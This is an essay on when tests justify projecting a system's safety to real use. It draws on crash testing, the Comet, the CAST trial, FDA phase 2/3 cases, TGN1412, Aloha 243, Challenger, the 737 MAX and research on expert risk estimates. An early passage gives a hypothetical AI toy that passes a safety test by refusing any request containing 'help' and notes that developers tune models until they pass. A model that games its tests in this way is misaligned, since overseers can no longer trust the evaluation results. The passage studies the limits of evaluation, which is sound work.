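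Projecting from fast crashes to slow ones also gives little information about crashes of a different shape. In 2012 the Insurance Institute began testing what happens when only the outer front corner of a car hits something. The first 11 models tested were all luxury or near-luxury cars. Cars like these did well in the older tests, but only three of the 11 earned one of the top two ratings in the new one.

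A reviewer could have named both gaps beforehand. Crash theory uses a short list of variables, such as speed, angle, point of impact, and the passenger's size and position. Anyone can check which of these the test held fixed.

### Whether sampling can replace theory

Stanovsky and colleagues underrate another way regulators can justify a projection. If a trial takes a random sample of the patients who will later use a drug, statistics alone supports extending the trial's results to the other patients, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Doctors used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of its effect.

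Stanovsky and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning fails for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, because nobody knows which features of an input the model relies on. They imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do, the toy can pass by refusing every request that contains it. It would then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request didn't include the word. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test set of any size indicates how a model will behave in future.

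In ordinary use, sampling can replace a theory, but only when future requests resemble the sample and nobody has tuned the system to it. If the regulator drew test requests at random from real children's conversations with the toy and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the toy's failure rate with similar children. That bound would no longer apply if children started asking for different things, or if somebody looked for requests that defeat the toy. Stanovsky and colleagues also point out that developers keep revising a model until it passes, and by then the test requests are no longer a fair sample.

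### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin needed more pressure, and each flight stretched the fuselage and let it relax again. Metal can crack after many such cycles even if no single cycle comes close to breaking it. In 1953 de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a front section of fuselage to see how long it would last. The section survived about 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window, and an airline would have needed many years to make that many flights.

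On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The Comets stopped flying while engineers made changes, and returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples after about 900 flights, killing 21. Investigators at Farnborough then put a third Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it. It burst after 3,057 flights, 1,221 real and the rest simulated. The test section had lasted about six times as long as this aircraft, 14 times as long as the one lost near Elba and 20 times as long as the one lost near Naples.

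The difference arose because De Havilland had already used the test section to check the cabin's strength, at up to twice the normal working pressure. The extra pressure permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and left those corners compressed. In the later test, this compression cancelled part of the tension in each cycle and delayed the cracks. The Comets in service had never undergone such a heavy overload, so their window corners lacked this protection.

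The test matched the conditions of real use fairly well, at least for cabin pressure, but the system tested was not the same as the one in use. De Havilland also had only one specimen, and even nominally identical pieces of metal can have very different fatigue lives.

A reviewer who asked for the specimen's history could have found the overload in the company's records. Recognizing that the overload mattered was harder, because most people would expect it to weaken the structure and make the later test more severe. The public inquiry under Lord Cohen accepted that de Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice. But a reviewer could have asked for a second test on an untouched section without knowing whether the overload had strengthened or weakened the first. It was enough to notice that the first section had been through an overload that the passengers' aircraft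 had not.

### The CAST trial

Drug trials often use a surrogate measure, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes, because the outcome takes years to appear. Some surrogates are reliable. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the amount of HIV in a patient's blood as a guide to whether AIDS will develop, because the evidence for that link is strong.

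In the 1980s many doctors relied on a surrogate measure with a weaker link to the outcome that mattered. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In a pilot study of about 500 patients, two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats in roughly 80 per cent of the patients who took them, compared with 37 per cent of those who took a placebo.

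The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also saved lives. The investigators first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only those whose extra beats subsided, which gave the drugs the best chance of showing a benefit. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had reduced their extra beats or to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989.

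Extra heartbeats can be a sign of a damaged heart without causing the patient's death. The drugs suppress them by slowing the electrical signals that make the heart contract. But in scarred muscle or muscle short of blood, a slowed signal can travel in a circle and set off a fatal rhythm. The surrogate, suppression of extra beats, did not measure this risk.

This time people knew what the evidence was missing. The US government's heart institute paid for CAST because nobody had shown that suppressing the beats prevented deaths. Cardiologists also knew that such drugs sometimes made heart rhythms worse. Even so, some doctors thought it unethical to give patients a placebo, and the investigators at first planned to test statistically only for benefit. A reviewer in 1985 could have identified exactly what was wrong with the evidence and still found few colleagues willing to withhold the drugs.

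### Twenty-two promising treatments

Other large trials have also contradicted promising earlier results, as CAST did. *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017), published by the FDA, describes drugs, vaccines and devices that did well in phase 2 trials but disappointed in phase 3. Phase 2 trials typically involve a few hundred patients and often use surrogate measures. Phase 3 trials involve more patients, last longer, and usually measure how patients feel, function or survive. In 14 cases the phase 3 trials failed to confirm that the treatment worked, in one they failed to confirm that it was safe, and in seven they confirmed neither.

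The FDA did not try to explain each result, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Treatment | Phase 2 result | Phase 3 result | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, for heart disease | Improved cholesterol levels | In over 15,000 patients, 58% more likely to die than on placebo | Surrogate measure |
| Semagacestat, for Alzheimer's disease | Lowered levels of a suspect protein in the blood over 14 weeks | Over 18 months, patients declined faster than on placebo | Surrogate measure, short trial |
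| Exhale stent, for emphysema | 35 patients improved | No better than a sham operation in over 300 patients | No comparison group |
| Lithium, for motor neurone disease | None of the patients on lithium died, against 30% of the others; 44 patients in all | 50% alive on lithium, 59% on placebo | Too few patients |
| Factor VIIa, for bleeding in the brain | Fewer deaths and less disability in 399 patients | No benefit in nearly 850 patients, and more blood clots | None obvious |

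Most of these treatments had a plausible explanation for why they should work. Torcetrapib blocked an enzyme that moves cholesterol from its "good" form to its "bad" one, and improved both levels as predicted. Yet patients on it were 25 per cent more likely to have a heart attack or another major cardiac event. These results are a reason to make the criterion that Stanovsky and colleagues proposed stricter. A causal theory supports a projection only if somebody has tested the theory through to the final outcome, and the evidence for the theory behind torcetrapib went only as far as the drug's effect on cholesterol.

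Factor VIIa is more troubling because the phase 2 trial looked sound. It had a placebo group and a fair number of patients, and it measured deaths and disability directly. Doctors also already used the drug for haemophilia. Chance may explain part of the difference, because companies pay for a phase 3 trial only when phase 2 goes well, so drugs with lucky results are more likely to advance. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 drugs work, and that a phase 2 trial gives a good result for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. On average, 8 working drugs and 4.5 useless ones would look promising, so more than a third of the good results would be false.

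The FDA's 22 cases cannot show how often phase 2 results mislead. The agency chose them to illustrate the value of phase 3 trials, at a time of growing interest in approving products without such trials, and it warns that the cases give no success rate. In the case of figitumumab, a lung cancer drug, the error was in the phase 2 result itself rather than in projecting from it. Pfizer retracted its phase 2 paper after finding that it had counted some patients as responding without confirming their tumour shrinkage.

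In one of the cases, two regulators reached different decisions on the same evidence. The CoStar stent, a tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, won approval in the European Union after a small trial suggested that it performed as well as other stents. The FDA required a large trial before approving it in America, and did not need to predict the result to do so. In that trial of 1,700 patients, 11 per cent of those with a CoStar had a heart attack, a renarrowed artery or another major cardiac event within eight months, against 6.9 per cent of those with a rival stent.

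For most of the treatments in the table, a reviewer could have identified the weakness from the design of the phase 2 trial alone, by asking what it measured, for how long, in how many people and compared with what. For Factor VIIa, a careful reviewer could have said only that the result of a single trial of 399 patients might be due to chance.

### TGN1412

A small German company, TeGenero, developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a molecule on their surface called CD28. TeGenero tested it on macaque monkeys, whose CD28 matches the human version where the antibody binds. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious harm.

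The standard method converted the dose the monkeys had tolerated to a human dose of about 16 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by ten for safety gave 1.6. TeGenero proposed to start at 0.1, 500 times lower than the monkeys' dose. Britain's medicines regulator approved the trial.

On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, doctors gave the antibody to six healthy men, starting about ten minutes apart, and a placebo to two others. Within about 90 minutes, all six men given the antibody were ill. Their T cells had released large amounts of the chemical signals that cause inflammation, and the men's organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

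Researchers later found a difference between human and macaque T cells that explains much of this. The human T cells that react most strongly, those already exposed to an infection, carry CD28, but the equivalent macaque cells have lost it. The antibody bound equally well to CD28 in both species, but in the monkeys it could not act on the type of cell that harmed the men. The monkeys would not have shown this reaction at any dose, so a safety margin of 500 did not protect the men.

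No reviewer in 2006 could reasonably have named the molecule missing from the monkeys' cells, because researchers identified it only after the accident. But a reviewer could have seen that the evidence of similarity was about binding, while the danger lay in what the cells did afterwards. The reviewer could also have calculated from the antibody's binding strength that the first dose would occupy about 90 per cent of the men's CD28 molecules, which is not a cautious starting dose for a drug designed to activate the immune system. The British government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, recommended that trials of such drugs begin with the smallest dose likely to have any effect, and with one volunteer before the rest. If the doctors at Northwick Park had waited two hours after the first man's dose, the other five would not have received the drug.

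## Why a decisive failure is often recognised only afterwards

After an accident like the one at Northwick Park, somebody usually says that nobody could have known. They may mean that the knowledge needed to foresee the failure didn't exist, or that there was a warning but it looked like many others that had come to nothing. Sometimes people say it even when somebody had understood the danger and others had decided to accept it. A regulator can do no more about missing knowledge than allow for it, but a warning leaves evidence in the file that a reviewer can find before the accident. Most disputed accidents involve some of each.

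### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, so that the skin would flap open and release the pressure gently. When Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, the skin flapped as intended. Boeing also pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, which was twice its design life and more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha aircraft had made, and found no major cracks.

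Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls the failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that engineers had good reasons to hold but that proved false. Boeing and the airlines assumed that fatigue cracks grow slowly, so inspectors would find one long before it reached 40 inches, the longest the design allowed for. On Flight 243, tiny cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivets, and they suddenly joined into one crack too long for the fuselage straps to stop.

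Downer's argument applies beyond aircraft, because engineers have to simplify any test and they use their existing theories to decide what to leave out. A mistake in those theories can therefore go undetected. He contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults combine by chance in a complex system, as at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. The same combination is unlikely to happen again. In an epistemic accident, however, the false assumption is built into every aircraft of the type, so it is likely to cause another accident until somebody discovers it. Downer expects epistemic accidents more often in innovative designs, because engineers have had less experience that could expose their mistakes.

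But much of the danger to Flight 243 was already known. *Boeing 737-200*, an online account of the accident by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes the joint's history. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load where skin panels overlapped, but it often failed to stick properly. Moisture then corroded the joint, and the load passed to the rivets, where cracks began. Airlines reported corrosion from 1970, and Boeing changed the design in 1972. By 1987 cracks had appeared at several joints on aircraft in service, and Boeing recommended inspecting all such joints. The FAA ordered inspections only of the pair it thought most likely to crack, partly because of the work involved, and the roof of Flight 243 tore from a joint that the order left out.

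The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1989) noted in a letter to Aloha's president that the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack at the same joint on another of its 737s. The board concluded that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage. A passenger also saw a crack in the fuselage while boarding Flight 243 but didn't tell the crew.

Engineers seem not to have known how suddenly small cracks could link up and defeat the tear straps. The FAA's account supports Downer on this point, since people knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand what they implied. Downer accepts that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation of Aloha, and says his argument doesn't depend on how Aloha is explained. He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is fallible, some accidents must result from reasonable mistakes. That follows,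 but it doesn't show how common such accidents are, and Downer himself thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational errors. He also admits that companies could use his idea to escape blame.

A regulator could have found a gap in the evidence without knowing how the cracks would link up. Boeing's fatigue test used a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory, and a later test used an old one that was also properly glued. Boeing had known since the early 1970s that many aircraft in service were not properly glued, and a reviewer could have pointed out that the tests did not cover them. The assumption about tear straps also led engineers to expect that any serious damage to the skin would be obvious, so they left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older 737s and the assumption went unchecked.

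### The Challenger launch

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is the best-known case of a warning that came to look harmless. The main account is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach these rings, but it damaged one on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage and judged that the joint would still seal with a good margin. Later flights came back with more damage, but each safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' judgement, and they gradually accepted more damage.

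Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, and the signs of danger seemed mixed, weak or routine at the time. Damage would appear on one flight but not the next. By 1985 it was common enough that another damaged O-ring didn't seem unusual.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked badly past the boosters' O-rings. NASA's managers thought the evidence about temperature was weak, since O-rings had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

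The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. A pattern appeared when the commission included the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four cold ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the dividing line after the accident.

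*Challenger* was also partly a case of people overriding a warning, since the engineers had objected to the launch for the right reason. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that NASA normally expected them to show that a flight was safe, but that evening they had to prove it was not. They did not have the data to prove it, and under the usual burden of proof they would not have needed to, because no Shuttle had flown below 53°F and nobody could show that the O-rings would seal in colder weather.

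### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. False readings from a faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, details the FAA's response. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the aircraft forces its nose down. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to change the software.

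On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the 737 MAX's flight-control software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate took into account the FAA's directive reminding pilots how to respond, and assumed that 99 in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, which staff of the House transportation committee call gambling with the public's safety. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency replied that it had used the estimate to validate the directive.

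The decision looks less strange given that the FAA expected new software by July 2019, so it was accepting the risk for about seven months rather than 30 years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. With just under 400 in service, the chance of another crash before the fix would then be 2 or 3 per cent.

The same arithmetic should have made the FAA suspicious of its estimate. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, airlines had about 240 MAXs and had been flying the type for 17 months, so the fleet had accumulated at most 340 aircraft-years. At a rate of one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of losing an aircraft by then was less than 4 per cent. Pilots had not yet received the reminder, which might explain some of the difference, but the estimate relied heavily on how much a reminder would help. In a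 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, when FAA guidance assumed four, and Boeing could find no record of having told the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the FAA's outdated guidance on such estimates and its lack of data on human behaviour, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

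The FAA also came close to finding Boeing's safety case insufficient. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to an inspector general's report described in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The FAA then reviewed Boeing's paperwork and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have learned from the safety assessment how MCAS worked or how its interactions with other systems might affect safety. Yet a February 2019 draft of the review reported no breach of the regulations. FAA managers were still considering the review when the second aircraft crashed.

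Senior officials did not treat the first crash as decisive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that he didn't know the details of the December estimate, and that the design relied on pilots to intervene. On 14 February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". The FAA had already concluded that the software on every MAX needed changing, so the crash was not a freak coincidence of the kind Perrow described.

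On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. It was the second new MAX to crash within five months. By 12 March China, Britain, Germany and many other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head said that he saw no basis for doing so and that no other country had supplied data to justify it. The next morning Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths. A part from the wreckage also showed that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon. According to AVweb, the inspector general found that the FAA had waited for better data and had not overruled its own staff. In effect, the FAA was asking for proof that the aircraft was dangerous, even after two crashes in similar circumstances.

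The MAX is the clearest of these accidents in which people knew of the danger beforehand, but saying that they overrode a warning is only loosely accurate. FAA staff had identified the fault and ordered a remedy, but they misjudged how soon it might cause another fatal crash, and it is unclear whether the agency's leaders ever saw the estimate. Two senior Republicans on the House committee were more forgiving. They said in a statement carried by Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), that the FAA had followed its certification process, relying on assumptions that "we now know" it must re-evaluate.

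### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group estimated how likely each outcome was without learning what had happened. Four other groups read the same account, but he told each group that a different outcome had occurred. They then estimated how likely each of the four had been, given the facts in the account.

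| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to the students who believed it had happened, even though most of these groups had read about an outcome that never occurred. Their belief also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to guess how students who hadn't heard it would answer. Their estimates of its likelihood were still too high.

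An accident inquiry does something very similar to guessing what uninformed people would have thought. Its members know which sensor failed and have to decide what a competent engineer should have noticed beforehand. The experiments don't show that any particular inquiry got this wrong, and students reading a paragraph about Nepal have much less to go on than investigators with thousands of documents. Some of the evidence was also written before the accidents, so it isn't a product of hindsight. The FAA's estimate dates from before the second crash, and Boeing's advice to inspect all the 737's joints dates from before the Aloha accident. But hindsight can make one document stand out from all the others the same person received.

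### How often a warning comes before a failure

Warnings look different before a failure than they do afterwards. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects will fail, and that warnings come before 90 per cent of the failures but also appear in 30 per cent of the projects that succeed.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project fails | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Project succeeds | 297 | 693 | 990 |
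| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

Investigators who study the ten failures will find a warning in nine of them, and may well conclude that somebody ignored the obvious. Somebody reviewing the projects in advance sees 306 with warnings, of which only nine, about 3 per cent, will fail. After a few dozen false alarms, most people would start to expect another one. The NTSB noticed the same effect among the inspectors at Aloha, who had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets while standing on scaffolding. It observed that an inspector who checks rivet after rivet without finding a crack naturally begins to expect that there are none.

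The warnings in this example are still useful, because a project with a warning is about 20 times as likely to fail as one without. Stopping every project with a warning would prevent nine failures and needlessly stop 297 good projects, or 33 for each failure prevented. That would be worth doing if a failure did more than 33 times as much harm as stopping a good project. A more specific warning would make the choice easier. If it appeared in only 3 per cent of the successful projects and still came before 90 per cent of the failures, about 23 per cent of the projects with a warning would fail.

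### Whether most disasters were preventable

Many people who study accidents think that foresight usually fails for ordinary reasons. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner examined British disasters and found that warnings had built up for years before each one. One was the 1966 collapse of a heap of coal mine waste at Aberfan in Wales, which killed 144 people, most of them children at the village school. Part of the heap had already slipped, and a local engineer had written in 1963 about the danger to the school below. Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at MIT, has argued that most accidents result from a failure to apply well-known engineering practices rather than from undiscovered scientific principles. On this view, people who call an accident unforeseeable are mostly excusing bad management.

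This evidence comes almost entirely from disasters. To know whether anyone could have told from the warnings at Aberfan that the heap was about to collapse, a researcher would also have to count similar slips and warning letters about heaps that did not collapse. Inquiries rarely make that comparison, because a heap that stays standing does not prompt an inquiry. Without the comparison, finding a warning before nearly every disaster does not show whether warnings predict disaster very well or hardly at all.

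This reply applies to vague and common warnings, such as complaints about staffing or a backlog of repairs. It is much weaker where the warning identified the mechanism and the place, as the letter about Aberfan did, or where a first accident had already happened. The missing comparison also doesn't always favour the people who carried on. For *Challenger*, the flights without damage made the danger of cold weather visible. If a known safeguard was missing, as Leveson says it usually is, people had a reason to add it whether or not they could predict an accident.

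The reply also concerns prediction, but a regulator can review a safety case without predicting whether the project will fail. A specific warning may still be a defeater that the developer has to answer, even if failure follows such warnings only 3 per cent of the time. Many of the 297 sound projects in the example could presumably answer the warning by showing that the part in question had passed a relevant test or that a backup could replace it. If 250 of them did so and none of the nine doomed projects could, 56 projects would still have an unanswered warning, and about one in six of those would fail.

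## How accurate expert reviewers have been

An expert reviewer can estimate how likely a system is to fail, or look for gaps in the argument that it won't. Researchers have tested the estimates more often, and the results for estimates are mostly discouraging.

### Estimating rare accidents

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed existing research from psychology, economics and forecasting to assess whether experts estimate the risk of a major accident more accurately than other people. They concluded that authority, experience and job title don't make risk forecasts more accurate. Some people may have a talent for forecasting risk, but only a record of their past forecasts could identify them, and major accidents are too rare to provide one.

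Rae and Alexander show that the studies behind this conclusion are weak. An influential early study compared laypeople with "experts" who included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed eight other comparisons and found that they checked only whether the groups gave different answers, not whether the estimates were accurate. One experiment with known correct answers asked insurance underwriters and laypeople about death rates. The underwriters did only slightly better, even though they dealt with death rates at work.

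Nobody has demonstrated that experts are better at estimating rare accidents, but that doesn't show they are no better. The paper's highlights obscure this distinction by stating flatly that expert estimates of risk "do not have superior accuracy", while the abstract accepts that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight on well-understood local causes. Experts have the greatest advantage where a few physical laws from one field govern the result. For example, a fire engineer can predict how smoke will fill a corridor, but that knowledge helps little in predicting how often people will prop open the fire door.

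People also get better at judging only if they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find that out the next day, but an engineer who predicts one core melt in 2.4 million years never will. Rae and Alexander suggest that such a figure is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, rather than an estimate of the remaining risk. In a related criticism of forecasts of extinction from AI, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people give a number more credit than a verbal judgement, even when no sound method produced the number.

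### Combining estimates

The highlights and the paper also differ about whether asking several experts helps. According to the highlights, methods of combining estimates "do not improve validity". The paper says that combining forecasts almost always improves them, but that a simple average captures the improvement.

Averaging experts' predictions helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose two experts predict 2 and 10 failures in a fleet, and the true number is 5. They are wrong by 3 and 5, or 4 on average, but their average prediction of 6 is wrong by only 1. If they had predicted 8 and 10, their average of 9 would be wrong by 4, no better on average than picking one expert at random. Nobody can tell beforehand whether all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

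Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions do better, but that may be too sweeping. The Classical Method, for example, first asks experts questions whose answers the organisers already know, then gives more weight to those who do well. It beat a simple average in 32 of 33 professional studies between 2006 and 2015 when researchers scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. It did less well on questions they had not used for this. Critics also doubt that skill on questions with known answers carries over to the question that matters, and nobody can check whether it does for a rare accident.

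Two of the biases that Rae and Alexander describe are especially relevant to safety cases, because the applicant writes the document. Experts give too much weight to whatever the document covers in most detail, when they should treat a thin section as a source of uncertainty. Their estimates also stay too close to the first number they see. If a reviewer read a summary that put the risk at one in a million, then 400 pages on pumps and three on operators, both biases would push the reviewer toward the applicant's view. Letting reviewers look for information themselves reduces the first bias, and asking them for a lowest and highest value before a best estimate reduces the second.

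### Seven engineers and an embankment

In an exercise at MIT in the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, reports that none of the seven ranges contained it.

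If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and their errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been (1/2)⁷, or less than 1 per cent. But their errors probably weren't independent, because all seven were judging the same embankment, presumably with similar methods, and one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all wrong. We can't tell from this exercise how often such experts are wrong. The result is still troubling, because experts should be at their best when judging a local mechanism governed by a few physical laws.

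The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), an address on risk in geotechnical engineering, describes experts as systematically overconfident about uncertain quantities. Yudkowsky cites a study of doctors who examined 1,531 patients with a cough. For the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia, the doctors put the chance at 88 per cent on average, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. The doctors may have overestimated partly out of caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than wrongly suspecting one.

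Engineers often have nothing better than expert judgement. After Hurricane Katrina, a team assessing 350 miles of flood defences around New Orleans had no time to reanalyse every stretch, so it relied partly on old design files and expert opinion. The Terzaghi lecture cites decades of research in which simple statistical models beat clinicians' judgement. But such models need many past cases, and a new technology has few or none.

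### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, the European ASSURANCE project asked seven teams to analyse the risks of the same ammonia plant. The plant supplied a fertiliser factory, and its largest tank held 15,000 tonnes of ammonia at −33°C. The teams came from organisations experienced in such analyses, including the consultancy Det Norske Veritas and a unit of Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. They received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions, then worked separately.

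Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results for 11 accidents that the project had selected for all the teams. Six of the teams estimated frequencies, and these are some of their highest and lowest figures, converted to years between accidents:

| Accident | Highest frequency | Lowest frequency | Ratio |
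|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | About 25,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years | 20,000 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | About 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 100 |
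| 4-inch pipe breaks | Once in 1,400 years | Once in 17,000 years | About 12 |

Nobody knows the true frequencies, so the exercise measured how closely the teams agreed rather than how accurate they were. But at least one team's estimate for the truck arm was wrong by a factor of more than 150, whatever the true figure is.

Many of the differences came from decisions about what to include. For the 10-inch pipe, one team analysed 10 metres and others 800 or 900. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, and another assumed only 20 hours. The team that analysed 10 metres still got the highest frequency, because it expected external impacts to cause most of the ruptures. The teams also took their failure rates from different databases. A regulator who read only one of the reports might have found every choice reasonable without realising how much the result depended on those choices.

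Stated error ranges don't solve this problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Another benchmark, associated with the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, had also used an ammonia plant. Its aims included finding the size and origin of the uncertainties, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The ASSURANCE results show that large uncertainties remained.

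Averaging also helps less when estimates differ this much. The simple average of the six frequencies for the truck arm is about one failure in 1,600 years, and one team's estimate accounts for 97 per cent of it. Averaging the logarithms instead, so that an estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low, gives about one failure in 67,000 years. The two averages differ by a factor of about 40, and a regulator who decides to use an average still has to choose between them.

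The teams agreed much more closely on what could go wrong. Their lists of scenarios differed in detail, but all seven identified the most important hazards. The six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent faults would have to occur together, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues say that such a count means little unless somebody also judges how good each safeguard is. The agreement on hazards is encouraging, though all seven teams could have overlooked the same one.

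### Drugs after approval

Drug regulators approve enough products for researchers to count what happens afterwards. In a 2017 paper in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. According to the summary in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent type of warning. Only three left the market for safety reasons.

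A third is not the FDA's error rate, because the agency approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks, and a drug can still pass that test after a new warning. Many side effects are also too rare for trials to detect. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a side effect can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a thousand cases among a million users. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the FDA has come to rely more on studies after approval to resolve such uncertainties, so a new warning may mean that these studies worked.

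Safety actions on cancer drugs are a poor guide to which approvals were mistaken. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 through a faster route that accepts surrogate measures. Later, 36 of them had a safety action, but only two left the market for safety reasons. The FDA converted 33 of the approvals to traditional ones, and 26 of those drugs (79 per cent) had a safety action, compared with six of the 11 drugs (55 per cent) that left the market for any reason. This difference could be chance, and a drug that stays in use has more time to collect warnings. But it is no evidence that a safety action means the original approval was wrong.

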